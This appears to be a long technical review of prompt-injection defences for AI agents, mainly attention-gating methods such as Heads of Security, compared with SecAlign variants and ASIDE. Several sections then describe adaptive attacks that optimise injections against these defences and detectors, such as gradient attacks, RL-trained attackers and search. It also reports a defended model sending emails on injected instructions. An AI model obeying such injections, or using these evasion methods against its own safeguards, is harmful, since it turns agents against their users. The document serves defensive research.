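With two instruction rules, eight others and a multiplier of 10, this factor is 2.8. But each of the other rules also falls from 1/10 of the total influence to 1/28, including any that the model needs to answer the question. Too strong a boost can therefore keep the model from doing its task. The paper gives an example from SpotLight, a related method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention. With a minimum of 40%, a model asked to define art in a sad tone expressed sadness but never defined art.

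InstABoost raised Llama 3 8B's success at expressing a requested emotion from 69% to 88% without changing its question-answering accuracy of 62.5%. Neither group tested its method on prompt injections. Both methods also treat everything outside the highlighted instruction alike, so they reduce attention to a document's useful facts as well as to any injection. *The Safety Operator* (2026) points out that these methods can strengthen an instruction but not weaken it, even when a safety rule is already causing false refusals.

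### How Heads of Security works

In Heads of Security, the software gives every token one of three labels. System prompts, user messages and the model's own output are labelled trusted, the results of tool calls are labelled untrusted, and the chat template's formatting tokens have their own label.

Each head has a gate between 0 and 1 for every pair of labels. One label belongs to the token that the model is processing and the other to the token that it attends to. The gates enter the usual formula as an extra term:

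attention weights = softmax(*qK*ᵀ / √*d* + log σ(*g*))

Here *g* is a learned number for the pair of labels, and the gate is σ(*g*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*g*)). Adding log σ(*g*) to a score multiplies the token's weight by the gate before rescaling.

Suppose a head processing a trusted token gives a weight of 0.45 to the user's request, 0.45 to an injected instruction and 0.10 to the template, and the gates are 1, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Multiplying each weight by its gate gives 0.45, 0.045 and 0.09, which sum to 0.585. Dividing by this sum gives new weights of about 0.77, 0.08 and 0.15. The request now has ten times as much weight as the injection.

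As with any change to the scores, only the differences between gates matter. Every gate starts training at 0.73, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. The gates never close completely. A gate of 0.1 lowers a token's score by 2.3, so an injection whose score is 2.3 higher would get its original weight back.

Llama-3.3-70B needs 46,080 gate parameters, one for each combination of nine label pairs, 64 heads and 80 layers. GPT-OSS-20B needs 18,432, including separate gates for its built-in attention sink. The models' own weights stay frozen.

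The training data consists of ordinary instructions with accompanying text, in which the researchers planted a second, unrelated instruction. For example, the user might ask for a recipe while the planted instruction asks about the history of yoga. Each prompt comes with a preferred answer, which carries out the user's instruction, and a rejected answer, which carries out the planted one. Training adjusts the gates to reduce

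loss = −log σ(β × (log *a* − log *b*))

where *a* is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the preferred answer, *b* is the same factor for the rejected answer, and β is 0.1. This objective is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The loss starts at 0.69, when *a* and *b* are both 1. If the preferred answer becomes ten times as probable and the rejected one a thousand times less probable, the loss falls to 0.34. For GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers made a single pass through about 16,400 such pairs.

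### SecAlign and ASIDE

The training method comes from *SecAlign* (2024), a rival defence that fine-tunes the model itself on preference pairs so that it prefers to answer the user rather than the injection. The software still has to mark untrusted text by placing it in a separate part of the chat template.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that the original training recipe makes agents much worse at completing tasks. Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks without the defence and only 6.2% with it. The training injections had always come at the end of the untrusted text, which taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own.

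Meta-SecAlign, the improved version, puts about half of the injections at the start instead. It also trains on the original model's own answers, so that the model doesn't learn another system's writing style. When those answers were used in both cases, varying the injection position raised AgentDojo utility from 15.5% to 84.5%. For the 70B model, Meta-SecAlign trains 349 million parameters in small add-on matrices, several thousand times as many as Heads of Security trains.

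Newer versions of this approach have appeared since Meta-SecAlign. *SecOPD* (2026) gives the model feedback on individual tokens instead of whole answers, and *SecPO* (2026) trains on injections that another language model keeps improving. Shilov and colleagues compare their method only with Meta-SecAlign and ASIDE.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks untrusted tokens by rotating their vectors before they enter the first layer. It divides each vector into pairs of components and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The same word therefore has a different vector in an instruction than in a document. The researchers then fine-tune the model on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, without any attacks.

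Averaged over six models, injections on one benchmark succeeded 4.9% of the time with ASIDE, compared with 14.7% for the same fine-tuning without rotation. On another benchmark, the reduction was smaller, from 45% to 36%. When the researchers gave planted instructions the unrotated vectors, the model followed them almost twice as often, which is direct evidence that the rotation matters.

In tests by Shilov and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B with ASIDE added completed only 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack. In 79 of the tasks it never got a result from a tool, and in one it said it was fetching a page but made no tool call. A control experiment suggests that ASIDE's rotation was the cause. After light fine-tuning on the same ordinary instructions, the model completed 64% of tasks without the rotation and 8% with it.

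Zverev and colleagues started from models without instruction training, whereas GPT-OSS-20B had already learned to use tools with unrotated vectors. The comparison therefore shows that ASIDE is hard to add to a finished model, but not how well it would work in a model that learned to use tools with the rotation in place.

### Results on fixed injections

The main tests used four benchmarks for agents. AgentDojo and LLMail-Inject were also used to test the attention detectors. WASP has a browsing agent carry out tasks on websites where an attacker has posted instructions. AgentDyn contains 60 tasks, averaging seven steps each, in shopping, software projects and daily life.

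The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate. LLMail-Inject has no test without attacks.

| Benchmark | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7% / 36.2% / 23.1% | 67.0% / 63.9% / 2.1% | 58.5% / 52.4% / 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | 33.7% / 30.9% / 18.5% | 41.7% / 38.3% / 5.4% | 18.3% / 18.4% / 1.4% |
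| WASP | 66.5% / 62.4% / 7.6% | 62.7% / 79.8% / 2.4% | 62.2% / 81.4% / 1.4% |
| LLMail-Inject | – / 80.2% / 2.1% | – / 84.6% / 12.7% | – / 82.4% / 0.0% |

Heads of Security has the lowest attack success rate on all four benchmarks. These benchmarks are static, and attacks optimised against the defended model, such as RL-Hammer and Claudini, can succeed much more often.

Meta-SecAlign increased the success of attacks on LLMail-Inject. In this test, the user asks only for a summary of some emails, but the model tried to call a tool in 30% of its answers, often to send an email with invented contents. Sometimes it used the recipient and text the attacker had specified. With Heads of Security, the model never called a tool.

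Meta-SecAlign's higher utility on AgentDojo has little to do with security. Chen and colleagues found in the logs that undefended Llama-3.3-70B often produced no usable tool call or kept repeating the same calls. Their training happened to reduce both faults. They saw no such improvement in three other models.

### The fall in utility on AgentDyn

On AgentDyn, Heads of Security lowered the share of tasks that Llama completed from 33.7% to 18.3%, or from about 20 of the 60 tasks to 11. The share fell similarly in the 560 test cases with an attack, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, although those cases reuse the same 60 tasks.

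One possible reason is that Heads of Security treated all tool results as untrusted, so it may have suppressed helpful instructions along with harmful ones. Every AgentDyn task includes at least one helpful instruction in outside text that the agent has to read to finish the task. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can score well on older tests by ignoring every instruction it finds in outside text. Real websites contain many useful instructions, such as a checkout page telling the agent to log in first.

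The results for GPT-OSS-20B fit this explanation. The researchers trained four sets of gates with increasing learning rates, which generally made the defence stricter. On AgentDyn, the attack success rate fell from 38% without a defence to 9%, 6%, 4% and 1%, while utility, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, fell from 58% to 55%, 50%, 50% and 42%. On AgentDojo, where helpful outside instructions are rare, utility stayed between 62% and 65%, compared with 66% without a defence.

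Meta-SecAlign also trains the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, yet it raised Llama's utility on AgentDyn. The model may still follow more of these instructions, both helpful and malicious, than it does with Heads of Security, since the attack success rate was 5.4% with Meta-SecAlign and 1.4% with Heads of Security. Meta-SecAlign also repaired Llama's faulty tool calls, which could hide a loss of utility from ignoring helpful instructions. AgentDyn's tasks are also longer than AgentDojo's, so small disruptions have more chances to cause a failure. Repeating the test with only the helpful instructions labelled as trusted would show how much they affect utility, but Shilov and colleagues didn't try this.

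### Effects on ordinary prompts

Heads of Security most clearly outperforms Meta-SecAlign on prompts that contain no untrusted text. Many standard tests put a few worked examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer to give. The table shows Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Test and number of examples | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Heads of Security |
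|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 93.0% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K, one | 93.7% | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| GSM8K, eight | 95.7% | 68.0% | 95.7% |
| MMLU, none | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| MMLU, five | 82.8% | 28.4% | 82.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, none | 67.8% | 68.6% | 67.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, five | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

Meta-SecAlign often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. It still had the knowledge it needed. When the researchers put each example in a separate conversation turn, its accuracy on MMLU with five examples rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. Chen and colleagues had used this format in their own evaluation, which explains why they didn't notice the problem.

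Similar errors occurred in longer conversations. Shilov and colleagues built 100 conversations with three unrelated requests each, one of which came with untrusted data. The undefended model and Heads of Security carried out nearly all the requests. Meta-SecAlign carried out the second request only 43% of the time when that request came with the data. In one conversation, it responded to a question about giving a mouse a cookie by returning to a recipe for Pad Thai.

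The training data is a likely cause, because every prompt in it has a single user instruction. Fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour in many ways that work on such prompts but fail on others. Heads of Security used the same kind of data, but its gates can only change how attention flows between tokens with different labels.

This also makes the comparison on ordinary prompts somewhat one-sided. When a prompt contains no untrusted text, only the gates between trusted text and the template can change the answer. Heads of Security therefore does well on these prompts almost by design, regardless of what its gates have learned about injections. This still benefits an operator who uses the same model for chat and for agents. However, the effect isn't always zero, since accuracy on MMLU with five examples fell from 82.3% to 80.0% on GPT-OSS-20B.

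### What the gates learn

For each head, Shilov and colleagues measured how far the gates shift attention away from untrusted text when the model processes a trusted token:

shift = log(gate for trusted text) − log(gate for untrusted text)

Gates of 1 and 0.1 give a shift of 2.3. A negative shift means the head attends relatively more to untrusted text than before.

Most heads in both models have a positive shift. In Llama-3.3-70B, the largest shifts are around layers 15 to 40 and 70 to 80, while in GPT-OSS-20B they are spread more evenly. This roughly fits the distraction effect, in which an injection pulls some heads away from the user's instruction. But the researchers don't check whether the heads that shift most are the ones that injections distract.

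A minority of heads attend more to untrusted text. To find out what these heads do, the researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails from LLMail-Inject and report any instructions planted in them. They then switched off the gates in one group of heads at a time.

| Gates in use | Model obeyed and sent an email | Model reported the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.0% |
| Only in heads that turn away | 0.31% | 3.6% |
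| Only in heads that turn towards | 0.32% | 28.2% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.1% |

The heads that shift attention towards untrusted text seem to help the model detect injections. With only their gates in use, the model reported 2.5 times as many injections as it did with no defence. The heads that shift attention away have the opposite effect, which is the stronger of the two when all the gates are in use, so the full defence lowers reporting from 11.0% to 3.1%.

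The model may therefore ignore an attack without alerting the operator, though a separate detector could raise the alert instead. With only the gates that turn towards untrusted text, the model in this table reported more injections and obeyed no more of them. But the undefended model already obeyed fewer than 1% of these emails, so the test can't show whether those gates would be enough against stronger attacks.

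Shilov and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from GPT-OSS-20B's internal vectors whether a token came from the user or from a tool. With Heads of Security, the classifiers recognised tool output much more reliably and rated injected text as less like the user's. Some improvement is expected, since the gates bring the labels into the model's computation. The result fits the view that injections work partly because the model mistakes where text came from.

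### Does each head need its own gates?

A simpler defence would reduce attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head and layer. The researchers tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, and the table compares it with three sets of learned gates. Each factor is the fraction of its attention weight that untrusted text keeps, relative to other text, before rescaling. Each entry in the last two columns gives the share of tasks completed under attack, followed by the attack success rate.

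| Change to attention on untrusted text | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% / 23.8% | 47.3% / 38.2% |
| Same factor everywhere, 0.24 | 60.8% / 11.1% | 50.5% / 24.3% |
| Same factor everywhere, 0.09 | 50.8% / 1.5% | 31.6% / 5.0% |
| Same factor everywhere, 0.04 | 22.6% / under 0.4% | 2.7% / under 0.4% |
| Learned gates, learning rate 0.01 | 64.6% / 3.4% | 50.2% / 8.9% |
| Learned gates, learning rate 0.05 | 61.8% / 1.7% | 45.9% / 3.9% |
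| Learned gates, learning rate 0.1 | 59.6% / 1.1% | 38.8% / 0.9% |

Simply turning down attention gives most of the protection. Scaling it by a factor of 0.09 stops nearly as many AgentDojo attacks as the learned gates do, and lowers utility by only three points compared with no defence. The learned gates' advantage is mostly in utility. At similar attack success rates, their task completion rate is about 11 points higher than with simple scaling on AgentDojo and 14 points higher on AgentDyn.

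Shilov and colleagues conclude that the gates have to differ between heads. The experiment doesn't isolate that, because the fixed factor is the same for every attending token as well as for every head. It therefore reduces attention between the words of a document, which could make the document harder for the model to understand. The learned gates can reduce attention from trusted to untrusted text without reducing attention within a document. Shuffling the learned gates between heads, with everything else unchanged, would be a better test.

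### What the method cannot decide

Someone has to supply the labels, and the gates offer no protection if a label is wrong. Labelling every tool result as untrusted is easy, but it isn't always suitable. For WASP, the researchers labelled the websites' fixed buttons and menus as trusted and anything users could write, such as posts and issue titles, as untrusted. This requires knowing how each website works.

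Heads of Security also labels the model's own output as trusted, so if the model copies an injected instruction into its reasoning or answer, the copy is trusted as much as the user's words. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

Some tasks require the agent to follow outside instructions, such as the steps for installing a software package. Shilov and colleagues recommend strict separation only for text meant purely as data, alongside other ways of deciding what the user has authorised.

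Other attacks don't need the model to obey a separate instruction. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the agent has to take the account number from the bill, and an attacker may have changed it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tests a related defence that subtracts a fixed direction from the internal vectors of every token in a tool result, so it also relies on labels. It resisted only 13 of 18 attacks that altered the details of otherwise legitimate tool calls.

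The gates also need standard attention, which calculates a separate weight for each earlier token. Some newer models save computation by using linear attention in many layers. Linear attention does not calculate these weights, so a gate has nothing to multiply in those layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, only every fourth layer uses standard attention.

*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) protects that model by directly editing the internal vectors of untrusted tokens. Small trained networks make the edits in every layer except the first, and the rest of the model stays frozen. On AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 12.8% to 0%, with almost no loss of utility.

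A much simpler edit, which adds one learned vector per layer to the untrusted tokens, did nearly as well as the full method on some tests. On a benchmark that scores how well a model separates instructions from data, the simple edit reached 98.4%, the full method 98.8%, and a model with no defence 24.3%. On attacks written by players of an online game, the simple edit let through 13.1% and the full method 6.4%. Telling the model which tokens are untrusted may therefore matter more than using attention to do it. Penman used different models from Shilov and colleagues, so a direct comparison would require running both methods on the same model.

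## Why must a defence be tested by attackers who know how it works?

Most of the attack success rates so far come from static tests, which use attack prompts written without reference to the defence. A real attacker can learn how the defence works and adapt the attack to it. Defences that stop nearly all fixed prompts often fail against adapted attacks, so a low success rate in a static test is only weak evidence of security.

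### Why fixed prompts overstate security

Most prompts in attack collections worked against some other system, often the same model without the defence. These prompts may depend on small details of that system. A new defence can block them by changing those details, without making the model much harder to attack with new prompts.

In tests on Qwen3-4B, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some of the defences that did best on static prompts, including Meta-SecAlign, let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacker optimised against them.

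Static tests can also rank defences wrongly. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares its layered defence with Self-Reminder and with spotlighting, which tells the model to treat part of its prompt as data. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B for 300 harmful requests.

| Defence | Static test | Adaptive attacker |
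|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-Reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On static prompts, Self-Reminder and spotlighting perform too similarly to tell apart. Against an adaptive attacker, spotlighting lets through almost twice as many attacks as Self-Reminder. The paper's explanation is that an attacker with several tries can persuade the model to stop treating text as data, while a plain reminder of the model's duties gives the attacker less to argue against. The layered defence does best against the adaptive attacker, but on a Qwen model the attacker still succeeded 45.0% of the time.

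A defence that beats another in static tests can do worse against adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two ways of training GPT-OSS-20B to resist prompt injection. The one that did better in static tests let through 57.4% of adaptive attacks, while the other let through 37.0%.

### What a fair test needs

A defence should be tested by attackers who know how it works. Computer security has long assumed that attackers have this knowledge, because a system that is safe only while its design stays secret becomes unsafe once the design leaks.

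The attacker's objective also has to include the defence. Against a detector, the attacker has to make the model comply and avoid being flagged at the same time. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested existing jailbreak detectors with an objective that weighs these two aims against each other, and their detection rate fell to near zero. A defence that changes attention weights, such as Heads of Security, has no separate detector to evade. In that case, the attacker has to optimise prompts against the defended model instead of reusing prompts made for the original one.

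More computing power helps an attack, but not enough if the attack is poorly suited to the defence. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, tested a version of Llama 3 8B protected by SecAlign. Ordinary GCG succeeded 6% of the time with its usual 500 steps and 12% with a larger budget, while their own attack succeeded 88% of the time with the same larger budget. Their attack used copies of the model saved during the defence's training, which outside attackers don't normally have. But a variant that needed only the weights of the original and defended models succeeded on 18 of 20 examples.

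A test should include several types of attack because an attacker needs only one of them to work, as Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. It should also include static attacks, which use fixed prompts, because adaptive attacks are not always stronger. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive injections, restored attack success against most defences that had stopped the static attack, but did worse than the static attack against some weak defences.

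Researchers also have to run the same attack, with the same budget, on the undefended model. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended model isn't evidence that the defence works. In the study by Yang and colleagues, ordinary GCG succeeded against the undefended models 98% to 100% of the time, so its low success rate against SecAlign was due to the defence.

A defence must also remain usable. Jia and colleagues want detectors judged by their false alarms and missed attacks at a fixed threshold, not only by AUROC. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the defended agent's utility with an undefended agent's.

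### The Attacker Moves Second

In the broadest test of this kind, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

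The defences fall into four groups:

- **Prompting:** spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted data) and RPO (which adds optimised text to the prompt).
- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- **Filters:** Protect AI's detector, Prompt-Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret knowledge:** Data Sentinel and MELON, which run hidden checks that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

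The researchers used four families of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning (which trains a language model to write better attacks), a search in which a language model repeatedly revises the most promising attempts, and a competition with more than 500 people. They chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, and checked apparent successes by hand because automated attacks sometimes learned to fool the scoring system.

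Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case tested. Data Sentinel's original paper reported that it missed almost no attacks, yet the attacker could redirect the model to a different task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from a reported 2% with AgentDojo's static attacks to 96% with the search attack.

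The next table gives the search attack's results against the other seven defences on 80 AgentDojo cases. Each cell in the middle columns shows the success rate of a static attack, then that of the search attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Utility with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 73% |
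| Protect AI | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 39% |
| Prompt-Guard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 58% |

(For Protect AI, the rates leave out some cases in which the attack could not work.)

GPT-5 Mini shows why the undefended baseline matters. The static attack never works on it, even without a defence, so every defence gets a perfect score. Under the search attack, Prompt-Guard makes no difference, while spotlighting and PIGuard offer some protection. PIGuard is also the strongest of the seven defences on Gemini, but it nearly halves utility.

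Part of the gap between the two rates comes from the number of tries. The static attack is a single template, while the search could make up to 800 queries per case and needed only one to succeed. It rarely needed all 800 queries. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard.

Attackers also succeeded more often when they knew how the defence worked. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

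At least one human participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual attempts failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, but people who could keep trying still got through.

None of the 12 defences reads or edits attention weights. The closest are spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which use wording to keep the model on the user's task, much as ABD's warning tries to draw it back to the harmful request. The study therefore doesn't show that attention-based defences fail. But it covers such different designs that a low success rate for static attacks on an attention-based defence deserves little trust until someone tests that defence the same way.

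### Why attackers can target attention scores

Attention weights depend on the input through smooth functions, so a white-box attacker can calculate how a small change in the input would affect them. Suppose a token has an attention weight of *a*, and its score before the softmax rises by a small amount δ. To a close approximation,

change in this token's weight = *a* × (1 − *a*) × δ

change in another token's weight = −*a* × *b* × δ

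where *b* is the other token's weight. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, raising the first token's score by 0.1 raises its weight by about 0.022 and lowers the second token's by about 0.016.

Attention scores come from differentiable operations on the token vectors, and so do the quantities that detectors calculate from the attention weights, such as Attention Tracker's focus score, attention entropy and the output of a linear probe. The attacker can therefore include the detector's score in the objective and optimise that objective with a gradient-based method such as GCG.

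Two studies confirm that optimised text can control attention even in models trained to resist injections. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) reached success rates of up to 70% with attention-aware attacks on SecAlign and a similar defence, StruQ. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, successive optimised suffixes steadily moved the SecAlign model's attention from the user's prompt towards the injection.

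Neither study required its attacks to evade an attention detector, and Yang and colleagues measured the same shift that Attention Tracker checks for. The results show that attackers can move attention, but not that they can make a model obey an injection while its attention looks normal.

Gradients don't guarantee success either. They describe tiny changes to token vectors, whereas an attacker has to replace whole tokens. Pandya and colleagues found that ordinary GCG worked about as well with randomly chosen candidate replacements as with candidates chosen using gradients. Attackers can also manage without gradients. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search used only each filter's confidence score and decision.

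Monitoring more attention heads may not stop an attacker who knows how the defence works. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites earlier attacks on detectors that read thousands of internal values at once. Those attacks made models give harmful answers while keeping the values close to those of harmless prompts.

### Does evading a detector weaken the attack?

An attention detector might be harder to evade than a text filter. The model can follow an injected instruction only if attention carries information from that instruction to the end of the prompt. If an attack works only by drawing attention to the injection, an attacker who keeps attention normal to evade the detector may also stop the model from obeying.

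The best support for this argument comes from Gupta and Tembey's *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026). They ran 2,000 injections through each of two recent open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, and checked which ones the model followed. They then measured how well several detectors separated the successful and the failed injections from 1,000 harmless prompts. One of the detectors, PIShield, is a classifier trained to recognise injections from the last token's internal vector. The table shows AUROC.

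| Detector and model | Successful injections | Failed injections |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker does best on the injections that matter most, those the model follows, while PIShield is better at recognising those the model ignores. An obvious injection may be easy to recognise and also easy for the model to refuse, whereas a shift in attention seems more closely tied to the model using the attacker's text.

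Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that the successful injections may also differ in wording, length or type. They strengthened some failed attacks by adding text that presented the injection as authoritative, and such attacks made up 41% of the successes on Gemma. That text might attract attention by itself, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because the gap was just as large on Qwen, where only 7% of the successes came from strengthened attacks. More seriously, the attacker never saw the detectors' scores, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone tries to lower them.

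Rewording an injection to evade a text filter can make it less effective. In an experiment in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a language model reworded 91 injections to look like ordinary document text, which also made their instructions less forceful. Only 15.4% of the injections both passed Prompt-Guard 2 with high confidence and still worked, and 16.5% did so against Protect AI's detector. But the attacker had only four rewordings per injection to choose from, so a longer search might have done better.

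*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a probe that reads the internal activations of one layer of Qwen3-4B. The probe caught every injection at a 5% false alarm rate. A suffix optimised against the probe reduced this to 48%, while the model still obeyed the injections. The same suffix hardly affected a separate text classifier, whose detection rate fell from 62.5% to 60.0%, so using two unrelated detectors may make evasion harder.

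An attack can probably evade an attention detector and still work. Attention Tracker reads only a few heads, and an injection can influence the answer through the others. Information from the injection can also reach the last token indirectly, through the tokens in between. And the detector's threshold has to allow for variation among harmless prompts, so the attacker only has to get the score into the normal range, not back to its usual value. Adaptive tests of attention detectors have given mixed results so far. Jia and colleagues found Attention Tracker largely ineffective, but Qin and colleagues found that BASIS blocked most attacks.

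A direct test would compare two attackers with the same budget, one trying only to make the model obey and the other also trying to keep the detector's score low. Researchers would then count how often the prompts that pass the detector still make the model obey. If the first attacker succeeds 90% of the time and the second 85%, evading the detector barely reduces the attacker's success. If the second succeeds only 5% of the time, the detector is measuring something the attack depends on. Repeating the test with a detector that reads randomly chosen attention heads would show whether the choice of heads matters.

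Researchers could test whether successful injections depend on the attention changes in the monitored heads by resetting those heads' attention weights to their values on clean data. If the model still follows the injected instructions, an attacker could in principle succeed without changing the attention in those heads. Gupta and Tembey call for both causal interventions of this kind and attacks that adapt to the detector.

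Even if evading a defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, the defence might not be enough to protect a system that lets attackers keep trying. Suppose evasion cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 10% per try. If the tries are independent, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs 29 tries instead of 5.

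## How have attention defences fared against such attackers?

The results of adaptive tests depend heavily on how well the attack suits the defence. On one benchmark, an attack using the model's gradients succeeded against Heads of Security 2% of the time, and 90% after researchers redesigned it for that defence. Researchers have tested most other attention defences only against standard attacks with small adjustments, and some defences appear to have had no adaptive test.

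### Attention Sharpening

Hu and colleagues ran GCG directly on models using Attention Sharpening, so that the suffix could adapt to the changed attention. They used the same 100 requests and attack settings as in their study of attention slipping. The average attack success rate across four models was 42% without the defence, 34% with the defence set to a temperature of 0.4, and 23% at 0.2.

At a temperature of 0.2, about two thirds of the total reduction in attack success came from Qwen2.5, where the rate fell from 63% to 11%. On Llama 3.1 it fell from 11% to 9%, a difference of two requests. Based on the overall averages, the mean rate for the other two models, Mistral and Gemma 2, fell from about 47% to 36%. Gemma resisted GCG at every temperature, so Mistral's rate probably stayed at around 50% or higher.

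The lower temperature also makes ordinary answers worse. In the static comparison, the researchers chose each model's temperature to limit this loss, so running every model at 0.2 could reduce utility more than that test showed. At the milder setting of 0.4, the defence stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

GCG was the only adaptive attack in the test, and sharpening may hinder it in a way that wouldn't help against other attacks. GCG uses gradients to choose promising replacements for tokens. With a temperature *T*, a small rise δ in a token's score changes its attention weight by about

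change in weight = *a* × (1 − *a*) × δ / *T*

where *a* is the token's current weight. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduces the middle token's weight from 0.24 to 0.007. The factor multiplying δ falls from 0.18 to 0.03, so the gradient contains much less information about that token, even if replacing it would have a large effect.

This may not matter much, since Pandya and colleagues found that GCG worked about as well with randomly chosen candidates on the models they attacked. Running PAIR against the sharpened models would help settle the question, because PAIR doesn't use gradients. Hu and colleagues included PAIR in their static test but not in the adaptive one.

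### Heads of Security against a trained attacker

RL-Hammer is a black-box attack that uses reinforcement learning to train one language model to write injections against another. The attacking model is rewarded when an injection works, so it needs only the target's replies. Shilov and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker and trained it on 310 goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Training took 1,240 steps of 80 injections each, about 99,000 in total. They tested each trained attacker on 100 new goals.

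The table shows attack success rates on GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Each row represents a separately trained attacker.

| Version the attacker trained on | Success with no defence | Success against Meta-SecAlign | Success against Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
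| Heads of Security | 89% | 46% | 3% |

On Llama-3.3-70B, the best attackers reached a success rate of 99% without a defence, 82% against Meta-SecAlign and 1% against Heads of Security. InjecAgent's fixed injections succeeded 0% of the time against all three versions, so a static test would have shown no difference between them.

Surprisingly, the attacker trained on Heads of Security did worse against it than the attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues think the first attacker had too few successes to learn from. During training, it succeeded against its main target only 3.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the other attacker.

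During training, the attacker writes eight injections for each goal, and training reinforces those that do better than the others. If each has a 3.2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, all eight fail 77% of the time. When that happens, the attacker learns nothing from the main target. Each attacker also trained against an easier model, but soon beat it almost every time, so that model provided little further guidance.

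On Llama, the attacker trained on Heads of Security had a training success rate of 0.0% against its main target. The 1% success rate on this model came from the attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign. The test therefore shows that attacks developed on other models rarely transfer to Heads of Security, but it is weaker evidence of what an attacker could achieve after learning to beat it.

An attacker with more early successes did much better. At low reasoning effort, an attacker trained on GPT-OSS-20B with Heads of Security succeeded 40% of the time in training and 36% on new goals. At the same effort, the best attackers reached 100% without a defence and 82% against Meta-SecAlign. Heads of Security still helped a great deal, but the 10% maximum applies only at medium effort. Low effort may also make the model itself easier to attack, which could help explain the higher rate.

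Luck in training can also make a large difference. Two attackers trained on Llama with Meta-SecAlign reached training success rates of 54% and 87%. The paper's error margins leave out this variation because they come from repeating only the final evaluation. A useful further test would take the attacker that already beats Heads of Security 10% of the time and train it further on that defence. At that rate, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 57% of the time, compared with 23% at a success rate of 3.2%.

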